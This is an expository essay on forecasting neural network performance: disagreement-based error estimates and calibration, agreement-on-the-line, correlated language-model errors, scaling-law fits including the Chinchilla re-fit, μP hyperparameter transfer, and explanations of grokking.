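Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found this for pairs of classifiers trained on separate sets of examples. It held approximately for ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), for kernel methods, and for decision trees on 92 small datasets, even when the classifiers were often wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, showed that it also held when the two copies shared their training data. The table gives their averages for 100 ResNets trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images each.

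| What differed between the copies | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Copies trained on the same images agreed slightly too often, so their disagreement underestimated their error by about 3 points. An estimate from only 250 held-out labelled images would typically be off by about as much. If those labels can be obtained, using them is probably better than training a second network. Disagreement is more useful when labels are expensive or privacy rules prevent people from viewing the inputs.

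Disagreement also worked well for ranking networks with different widths, learning rates and batch sizes. Kendall's τ was generally above 0.85, though it fell to about 0.6 among networks that all used data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or all trained without it. Even 0.6 is higher than the score of any complexity measure in the 2019 comparison, but that comparison used different networks, and disagreement has the advantage of using unlabelled test images.

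### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

On many inputs, runs disagree with each other more often than they make errors, and on many others they disagree less often. These differences cancel only on average, so disagreement on a single input is not a reliable estimate of the chance of an error there. Nakkiran and Bansal therefore rejected the explanation that every run gets the easy inputs right and guesses at random on the rest. If this were so, a run would be as likely to match another run as to match the correct label on every input.

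Jiang and colleagues' explanation starts from all the networks that a training procedure could produce with different seeds. The share of these networks that predict a class for an input is treated as the probability of that class. The collection is calibrated if these probabilities match the real frequencies, so that of all the inputs that 90% of the networks classify as "A", 90% really are A. They proved that if the collection is calibrated on some distribution of inputs, the expected disagreement between two networks equals the expected error of one network on that distribution. The theorem holds for any learning method with some randomness, even if the inputs come from a different source than the training data.

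With two classes, the proof is short. On inputs that 90% of runs call A and 10% call B, two runs picked at random disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. If the runs are calibrated, 90% of these inputs really are A. A random run is then wrong on 10% of the A inputs and 90% of the B inputs, so its error rate is also 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Calibration makes the correct labels statistically similar to the answers of one more run, so a random run disagrees with the labels as often as it disagrees with another run.

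Now suppose only 70% of these inputs are A. Disagreement is still 18%, because it does not depend on the labels, but the error rises to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34%. In general, if a share q of runs say A and a share p of the inputs are A,

error − disagreement = (q − p)(2q − 1)

When most runs predict A, overconfidence (q above p) makes the error rate higher than the disagreement rate, and the effect is largest when nearly all runs agree. Overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others, so the two rates can match even without calibration.

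When calibration is imperfect, Jiang and colleagues define a calibration error, which adds up the mismatches between probabilities and frequencies over all classes, and prove that the gap between test error and disagreement cannot exceed it. On CIFAR-10, copies with different images and starting weights had a calibration error of 0.044 and an actual gap of 0.012. Copies that differed only in starting weights had a calibration error of 0.098 and a gap of 0.030. The calibration error was larger for the group with the worse estimate, but the bound is loose, and for that group it implies only that the test error lies between about 21% and 41%. The theorem also concerns averages over many runs, and does not fully explain why a single pair usually gives a good estimate.

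Random label errors can also break calibration. Suppose that 15% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, in both the training and the test data. If a learner always finds the true rule, its training runs never disagree, but each has a test error of 15%. A classifier that assigns the label of the nearest training example would pick up the noise, and both its error and its disagreement would be about 25.5%. Nikolaou (2026) proves in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* that the two rates match for this nearest-neighbour rule, but that for learners that ignore the noise they differ by the lowest error any classifier could achieve. For such learners, disagreement therefore tracks the avoidable part of the error, which is close to the total error only if the labels are clean.

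### Checking calibration needs labels

Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained them further on one style and tested them on the others.

| Trained on | Tested on | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | Art | 25.6% | 25.3% | 0.11 |
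| Art | Sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% | 0.24 |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% | 0.52 |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% | 0.85 |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% | 1.07 |

The estimate fails badly where the calibration error is large, as expected from the theorem. But someone who had only unlabelled cartoons would have seen the photograph-trained networks disagree on 21% of them, with no reason to suspect that the error rate was 67%.

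Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. It is meant to avoid labelling the new inputs, but checking calibration on those inputs requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. They also show that the theorem is simpler than it looks, and give a much shorter proof. The expected disagreement is the collection of runs' own predicted error rate, and calibrated predictions of error should be right on average.

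Calibration also may not carry over from one set of inputs to another. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its test set and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Calibration got worse on both test sets as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10.

Jiang and colleagues accepted the circularity and added it as a caveat to the final version of their paper. They argue that calibration seems safe to assume when the new inputs come from the same source as the training data. This is reasonable, but calibration is then a linking assumption based on past experiments, since the theorem cannot be used to predict when it will hold. Poor calibration does not always ruin the estimate. Kirsch and Gal found that test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration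 measures do not explain.

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes a method that does not assume calibration. It takes a simpler model with a proven limit on its error, called a generalisation bound, and counts how often the network disagrees with that model. If the simple model is wrong on at most 10% of inputs and the network differs from it on 5%, the network is wrong on at most 15%, apart from sampling error. The method is useful only if the simple model is accurate and the two models mostly agree.

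### Agreement on the line

In 2021 John Miller and others found that, for many changes of data, a model's accuracy on the new data is almost a linear function of its accuracy on the original data when both are plotted on a suitable scale. They called this pattern "accuracy on the line". Recht and colleagues' results on their rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set are an early example. Fitting such a line normally requires labels for the new data.

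Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. When accuracy is on a line, the agreement between pairs of neural networks usually falls on nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. The line has the form

Φ⁻¹(new) = a Φ⁻¹(old) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The researcher fits a and b to the agreement rates, then applies the line to each network's accuracy on labelled original data. For the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement rates gave a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. A network with 90% accuracy on the original images should therefore get about 81.4% of the new ones right. The line fitted to actual accuracies gives 80.6%.

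The table compares the average errors of three estimates, in percentage points. The confidence method counts how many of a network's predictions exceed a confidence threshold chosen on labelled original data. Plain agreement uses the agreement rate as the estimate of accuracy. R² measures how closely the agreement rates fit a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| New data | R² | Agreement on the line | Confidence method | Plain agreement |
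|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |

Where the line fits well, the confidence method is nearly as accurate, and it was better on ImageNet, but it did worse on networks with low accuracy. The line's main advantage is that researchers can tell from a poor fit, without any new labels, that the estimate may be unreliable. The wildlife and cancer images are clear examples. This partly answers Kirsch and Gal, but the method needs labelled data from the original source and, for its better version, at least three networks. These can be saved copies from a single training run, though the errors are then somewhat larger.

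The calibration theorem does not explain this result. Baek and colleagues point out that the result also holds for networks with different architectures, whose agreement does not equal their accuracy. The two lines did not match for other methods, such as random forests. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) analysed models with a random, frozen first layer and found that the lines for disagreement and error can have different intercepts. Even a good fit does not guarantee a good estimate. If a hospital changes its criterion for a diagnosis, the correct labels change, but the networks still give the same answers to the same scans, so their agreement does not change.

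### Language models

Copies of one pretrained language model may be too alike for the method to work, because they inherit the same mistakes. Saxena and colleagues tested this in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and OPT models many times to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tried them on passages from Reddit. The estimates of the copies' scores were off by about 3.5% on average when the copies had different random output layers, and by 9.6% when only the order of the training data differed. Fine-tuned models built on different pretrained models, including Llama 2, also fell on a common line. The method was unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning, and they left long-form writing for later work.

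Few people can afford to train a large language model twice, so recent tests mostly compare models from different companies. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5-Turbo and Qwen3.5-Plus to infer people's ethnicity from their names. Across eight settings, agreement among the three models had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their accuracy. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tests models on eye charts. A model's agreement with the most common answer was close to its accuracy, for example 67.7% against 64.1%. On one chart, however, the models shared a tendency to answer "right", which happened to be correct.

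Shared mistakes are common elsewhere. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies were both wrong on about 22% of a benchmark's questions, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Their disagreement would have revealed almost none of these errors. The paper also shows that more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

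This is the overconfidence described in the theorem, and it should make accuracy estimates too high. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) tests two methods that infer accuracy from models' answers alone. Both ranked the models almost perfectly (correlation 0.97) but overestimated every model's accuracy, by 10 and 14 points on average. Agreement may therefore be more reliable for ranking models than for estimating their error rates. The problem may also be growing. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared which sentences people and models picked out of documents. After correcting for chance, two models from 2026 agreed about three times as much as two from 2024, and far more than two human readers did.

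### What the theorem added

Researchers could have used the match between disagreement and error without a theorem, as they do with agreement on the line. The theorem adds a reason to expect the match in new networks and datasets, as long as calibration holds, and it predicts that shared overconfidence will make the error estimate too low. But it does not predict which networks will be calibrated, and the most useful extension to changed data came from further experiments.

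Theory has a larger role in Nikolaou's work, because it determines how to make the measurement. To choose between models that fit noisy training labels perfectly, he proposes picking the one whose predictions depend least on the particular training sample. With two trained copies of each model, that is the model whose copies disagree least. His analysis predicts that two copies trained on separate halves of the data should be a better guide than the five copies from five-fold cross-validation. Those five share most of their training examples, including wrong labels, so they agree because they have fitted the same errors. His experiments confirmed this prediction.

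On 15 real datasets with noisy labels, models chosen by agreement between training runs came closer to the best available model than those chosen with a held-out test. The gap was 60% smaller, though the method took about 1.25 times as much computation. The held-out test did worse partly because its labels were few and noisy. Choosing by agreement can fail if some candidate models are too simple for the task, since different runs of such a model may agree closely while making the same mistakes.

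## Predicting large models from small training runs

Developers would like to know how good a large language model will be before they pay to train it. They usually train a series of much smaller models, fit a scaling law to the results and extrapolate. The most widely used formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss on held-out text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is the floor, which no amount of scaling removes. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. The researcher finds the five constants E, A, B, α and β that best fit the small runs, then puts in the N and D of the planned model. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so the formula also shows how to divide a fixed budget between a bigger model and more text.

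OpenAI used a simpler version for GPT-4, with total computation as the only variable. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company made its forecast shortly after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the forecast was highly accurate. *Predict before you train* (2026) gives exact figures for models trained on particle-physics data. The researchers fitted the law to small runs and then trained five larger models, using up to 113 times as much computation as any run in the fit. The forecasts were off by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at most.

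### How much depends on the fit

The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models and used the results to plan a larger one called Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 of the runs from the colours of points in a published chart, and fitted the same formula again. The two results were

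original: L = 1.693 + 406.4/N^0.339 + 410.7/D^0.285

re-fit: L = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

The standard errors in the re-fit are 0.03 for the floor and 0.02 for each exponent. The table shows the two formulas' predictions for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, calculated with unrounded constants.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Original fit | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
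| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.79 | 1.88 |

The two formulas give almost identical predictions in the middle of the data but diverge beyond it. For the largest model, the original formula predicts a loss below the re-fit's floor, so no model could reach it if the re-fit is right. The original constants also imply training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the re-fit implies about 20. With the same compute budget, the original ratio would mean training a model about half the size on nearly twice as much text. Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with their two other estimation methods.

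The cause was that the program searching for the best constants had stopped too early, because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This also made the published uncertainty far too small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 training runs.

Even when the search is correct, the fitted values can depend on how errors are measured. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits 217 of the Chinchilla runs and gets a floor of 1.905 if it measures errors in the loss itself, or 1.893 if it measures them in the logarithm of the loss. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the Chinchilla study's key results hold under three ways of counting the models' parameters.

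In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for all the constants that fit a set of runs about equally well. On four published sets, they found constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard method. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute budget in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach the same loss. Part of this spread arose because the standard method had missed the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75. They proved that their algorithm finds the whole range of forecasts from near-best fits. This is a real contribution from mathematics, though the guarantee assumes that the formula is right.

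The floor is particularly hard to estimate from small models, because their losses are well above it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Small-Scale Experiments*, where they compared putting a transformer's normalisation layers before or after the main computation in each block. If they fitted a separate floor for each design, "after" was predicted to overtake "before" at sizes larger than any they had trained, but if they assumed a common floor, "before" stayed ahead. They preferred "before", which did better at the sizes they had tested and was easier to tune. Researchers had reached the same answer in 2020, after nearly three years and a theoretical analysis of gradients at the start of training. Lourie and colleagues used only small experiments, although they already knew what the answer should be.

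Small runs can also mislead when the developer chooses their training settings poorly. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they found no reliable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

Data from the start of a large run can also improve forecasts of its loss. In August 2026, *Meta Models* (2026) recorded advance predictions for a large training run by Marin, an open language-model project. Marin's own power law, which assumes a loss floor of 1.5, was wrong by 0.058 on average. A general-purpose statistical model was wrong by only 0.022, but it also used data from the first 4% of the large run. With data from only the smaller runs, its error was 0.079, worse than the power law's. The run crashed about 15% of the way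 through, so nobody could check either forecast of the final loss.

### Why the best learning rate changes with width

Developers cannot try 256 combinations of settings on their largest model, so they need to know how the best settings for a small network change as it grows. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, and in an ordinary network its best value falls as the layers get wider.

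A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The starting weights are random, so the terms largely cancel, and developers choose the size of the weights so that the sum is about 1 at any width. Training moves the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. If each input has size 1 and the optimiser is Adam, which moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, then one step with a learning rate of 0.001 can change the sum by about 0.26 in a layer of width 256 and by about 8 in a layer of width 8,192. The change in the wider layer is about eight times the size of the original sum, so it overrides what the unit was computing before. To keep the change the same size at any width, the learning rate for these weights has to fall in proportion to 1/N.

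The output needs separate treatment. In a network with one hidden layer, it is a sum over N units, each of which contributes a term hᵢ(x) of size about 1. Theorists have studied two ways of scaling this sum:

f(x) = (1/√N) × (h₁(x) + … + h_N(x))

f(x) = (1/N) × (h₁(x) + … + h_N(x))

Suppose a network has N = 10,000 units and training has to change its output by 1, with every unit contributing equally. With 1/√N scaling, each unit's term only has to change by 0.01. This change approaches zero as the network gets wider, which gives the fixed features of the neural tangent kernel. With 1/N scaling, each term has to change by 1 however wide the network is, so the features change during training. This is the mean-field limit, in which a theorist follows the distribution of the units instead of each unit separately. The output starts close to zero, because the 10,000 random terms nearly cancel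 and average only about 0.01, but it can grow quickly during training.

The mean-field papers of 2018 dealt with networks with a single hidden layer, and Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended the idea to deep networks. They wrote each setting as a constant multiplied by a power of the width N, such as η = η₀N^c for the learning rate, and asked which powers give sensible training as N goes to infinity. Simon and colleagues describe it as remarkable that whenever training neither explodes nor leaves the network unchanged, the features either stay frozen or evolve. Yang and Hu called the version with evolving features the maximal update parameterisation, or μP.

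If networks of different widths all approximate the same infinite-width network, the best constant η₀ should be nearly the same for all of them, which makes hyperparameter transfer possible.

### Tests of hyperparameter transfer

Yang and others tested this in 2022 on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train the large model, which beat the published results for the original model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run. Nobody tuned the large model directly, so the transferred settings were good but may not have been the best available.

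Others have since applied the method to other kinds of model. *Toto 2.0* (2026) describes a family of five time-series forecasting models. Its developers note that without μP, the best learning rate can shift tenfold with width. They tuned a small model under a variant of μP and used the same settings for all five sizes.

A scaling scheme could transfer the learning rate well and still perform poorly. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) proposes three checks beyond whether the learning rate is stable: whether the final loss follows a predictable law, whether a small error in the learning rate does more harm as the network widens, and whether the scheme leads to a worse loss in very wide networks.

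Large models may also train well under a wider range of settings than small ones. Lourie and colleagues chose training settings at random and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. The share rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for models with 134 million. They think this is probably why many different transfer methods work reasonably well. If so, a successful transfer is weaker evidence for the theory behind it. They add that the pattern might change under μP.

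The theory also does not fully explain why transfer works in practice. Simon and colleagues point out that it describes networks of infinite width, while practical networks have widths far smaller than the size of their datasets. Transfer is useful only if the best settings stabilise at modest widths, and the theory does not predict the width at which they do. Later studies suggest that, under μP, a small set of network statistics converges quickly as width grows and largely determines the best settings.

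*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* notes that rough calculations like the one above are enough to rederive μP, and that Yang's papers make them rigorous using random matrix theory. One could also choose a large model's learning rate without either, by finding the best learning rate at several small sizes and fitting a power law to it. Lourie and colleagues list several groups that have done this.

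The purely empirical method needs training runs to estimate an exponent that the theory gives without any, and the right exponent differs between the layers of a network. So some theory clearly saves work here. The case for the full mathematical theory is weaker, since the rough calculation gives the same rules. But a short derivation is easier to find when the answer is known, and the method was first derived the longer way.

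### Exponents from the statistics of text

Hyperparameter transfer makes small runs a better guide to large ones, but it does not predict how fast the loss will fall. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict this for the case where the amount of text is the only limit on performance. They start from the idea that more data lets a model make use of words further back in the text. The derivation has four steps:

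1. Tokens that are close together in a text are more strongly related than tokens far apart. The strength of the relationship falls with the distance n between them roughly as n^−β.
2. A model that learns from P tokens sees these relationships through sampling noise of about 1/√P. It can detect them only where n^−β is larger than the noise, which means up to a distance of about P^(1/2β).
3. The next token becomes easier to predict as one takes more of the preceding text into account. With n preceding tokens, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its floor by an amount proportional to n^−γ.
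4. If the model quickly learns to use all the text within its reach, its loss depends mainly on how far it can reach. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3 gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/2β).

They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.325/1.76, or about 0.185. Training on ten times as much text should let the model look 3.7 times as far back and reduce the excess loss by 35%. The table compares the predicted exponents with those measured in transformers trained on increasing amounts of text.

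| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted exponent | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Measured, first 5 dataset sizes | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured, first 8 dataset sizes | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Measured, first 12 dataset sizes | 0.149–0.175 | – |

The agreement is good, particularly as the researchers did not adjust the formula to fit the learning curves. They also tested the mechanism more directly by measuring, for each n, how the loss on a token with n tokens before it fell as the training data grew. The theory predicts that these curves, which look very different, will coincide after dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ. The rescaled curves nearly coincided, although a small version of Llama trained on TinyStories fitted better with a β of about 0.65. The results also supported step 4 where the researchers could check it.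 For tokens with up to 12 others before them, the model's remaining errors fell faster than the predicted rate for the loss as a whole.

The formula does not yet save much work in forecasting. Cagnetta and colleagues could calculate β by counting pairs of tokens, but they had to estimate γ from the losses of a model trained on their largest dataset, and anyone who has trained that model already has the end of the learning curve. The formula also gives only the slope of the curve, so forecasting the actual loss would still require a measured starting point and an estimate of the level at which the loss flattens out.

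The floor may also distort the test results. The derivation includes a floor, but the researchers didn't subtract it from the losses before fitting the power laws that gave them γ and the measured exponents. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. The comparison in the table is still fair, since both sides leave it out, but the slope would have to flatten as the loss approached the floor. The lower exponents at the larger TinyStories sizes could be an early sign of this. Cagnetta and colleagues also expect a decline, but because the useful distance is approaching the maximum length of text the model can read. In their experiments that distance reached only a few tens of tokens, and they don't know whether the same mechanism operates in commercial models, which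 train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once.

Barkeshli and colleagues also challenge the wider idea that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points, where each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour. The data contained no power laws, yet the loss followed one as either the model or the dataset grew. Only the current position in a random walk helps to predict the next, so the power law cannot come from the model learning to use earlier positions. This does not refute Cagnetta and colleagues' explanation, because power laws may have more than one cause.

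A second experiment is harder to reconcile with their theory. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on real text and on text from increasingly simple language models, the simplest of which generated each token from only the previous one. The exponent for data stayed at around 0.5 for all of these texts, even though the simplest had none of the long-range structure that is supposed to determine it. The two studies used different networks and fitting methods, so the conflict may be superficial. Training both kinds of network on the same series of simplified texts, with the same treatment of the floor, would help settle this.

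### From loss to abilities

People care more about whether a language model can write a working program or answer a medical question than about its average loss, but these abilities are harder to forecast. As models grow, some abilities appear suddenly, some get worse, and some get worse before they get better. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

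One approach is to forecast the loss and then convert it into a test score. This works if models with the same loss have the same abilities, and there is good evidence that they do when they are trained on the same data. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), average benchmark scores fell on a single curve when plotted against the loss, whether the models were trained on the same text repeatedly or also on paraphrases of it. But any error in forecasting the loss carries over to the score. The same study used models with 14 and 30 million parameters to predict the losses of models 2 to 20 times as large, with a typical error of about 8%. That error is large, since by the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, going from 1 billion parameters to 70 billion reduces the loss by only 22%.

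Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion also fails when the training data change. This is a serious limitation for developers, who often want to know which data to use. And a curve for average scores is of little help in predicting behaviour that the training data don't determine, such as which rule the bracket networks would follow.

The alternative is to fit a curve directly to the test scores, without using the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) did this for a set of benchmarks and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation, with an average error below 3 percentage points. It excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because their results were too noisy. The method can therefore predict how an ability will improve once small models have begun to show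 it, but it can't predict when the ability will first appear.

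## Predicting delayed generalisation in small networks

Grokking is an extreme case of a sudden gain in ability. A network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then learns to generalise within a short stretch of training. Grokking is a good test of whether theory can predict a sudden change because researchers can reproduce it quickly in small networks and have worked out the algorithm that some of these networks learn.

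### The delayed jump

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

In their best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance until about step 100,000, and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. The test loss rose for most of the delay, so further training would have seemed harmful.

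The wait also depends heavily on the amount of data. In another task, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. For one of the more complicated formulas, x³ + xy² + y, the networks never generalised in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table. A flat test curve therefore may or may not be followed by a jump to perfect accuracy.

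### Addition on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and its test accuracy jumped after about 10,000 passes through the training data. By then the network was adding numbers by combining rotations around a circle.

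A 12-hour clock shows the idea. To add 9 and 5, turn the hand 270° for the 9 and another 150° for the 5. The hand has then turned 420°, which leaves it at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network scores every possible answer c by how closely it matches the final position:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle the hand turns for each hour. The right answer always scores 1. With w = 30°, however, the answer 3 scores 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. Adding a second hand that turns 150° for each hour separates them better:

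| Answer to 9 + 5 | Slow hand | Fast hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five hands, whose speeds they call key frequencies. The hands turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast as one that goes round once every 113 steps. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score about −2.

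The network stores each number as the sines and cosines of its angles, then combines them using the trigonometric identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in its outputs. Deleting everything else from the outputs reduced the loss by 70%, while deleting any one key frequency increased the loss substantially.

### Measures that change before test accuracy

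Nanda and colleagues used the algorithm to define two measures that they could compute at any point in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its outputs keep only the key frequencies, and it falls as the rotation method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data with those frequencies removed, and it rises when the network stops relying on memorised answers.

| Passes through the data | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
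|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The rotation method developed gradually over about 8,000 passes, with no visible improvement in test loss. Test loss then dropped suddenly when weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers, which had been making the network's outputs on new pairs less accurate.

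This explains the jump well but does not forecast it. The researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network, and another random seed can lead to different ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from a finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Later work partly solved this problem by summing the contributions of all 56 possible frequencies, so one needs to know only the kind of algorithm to expect. Even then, someone watching the measure during training would not know what value it must reach before the jump. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would happen.

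### Two solutions in competition

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, used a theory of grokking to predict behaviour that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. They suppose that a network can fit the training data by memorising it or by a general method such as rotation. Each solution uses a circuit, meaning a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into outputs. Training minimises

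loss on the training data + ½α‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α is the strength of weight decay. If both circuits fit the data equally well, the one that needs smaller weights gives a lower total. Varma and colleagues call it the more efficient circuit. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorises first, then gradually shifts its weights to the general circuit because doing so lowers the total.

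The amount of data decides which circuit is more efficient. Memorising another example requires more weight, whereas the general circuit already gets it right. With D training examples, the penalties on the two circuits are equal when

½α‖θ_mem(D)‖² = ½α‖θ_gen‖²

The left side grows with D and the right side stays the same. The critical dataset size is the value of D at which they are equal. With made-up numbers, if memorising needs a squared weight size of 1 for each example and the general circuit needs 1,000 in total, the critical size is 1,000 examples. α cancels, so stronger weight decay may speed up the change but should not move the critical size.

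The researchers first checked the premise about efficiency, again using addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on datasets large enough that the networks relied almost entirely on rotation. As the datasets grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce outputs of a given strength, while the others did not. Results varied a good deal between seeds.

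### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory implies that a network should lose its ability to generalise if it continues training on too little data. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, which gave perfect accuracy, and then continued training on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds for each size.

On the smallest training sets, the networks still got every training example right, but their accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero. With somewhat more data, accuracy on those pairs stayed high, and the transition from low to high accuracy was sharp. Changing the strength of weight decay barely altered the curves, as predicted. The researchers also found ungrokking in nine other tasks, and in most of them the threshold again did not depend on weight decay.

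The other new effect, semi-grokking, should occur near the critical size, where neither circuit has much advantage. The network might then settle on a mixture of the two, and its test accuracy would rise only to a middling level, long after it had fitted the training data. The theory allows this but does not require it, because training might instead settle on one circuit. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended this way, including one with 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully.

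Ungrokking is the more impressive result. From Power and colleagues' experiments, one might have expected a new network with very little data to take extremely long to generalise, but not a network that had already generalised to stop. Networks are known to forget old tasks when trained on new ones, but here the researchers added nothing new. Someone who knew about forgetting might have guessed that accuracy would fall, but would have had little reason to predict a sharp threshold that weight decay does not move.

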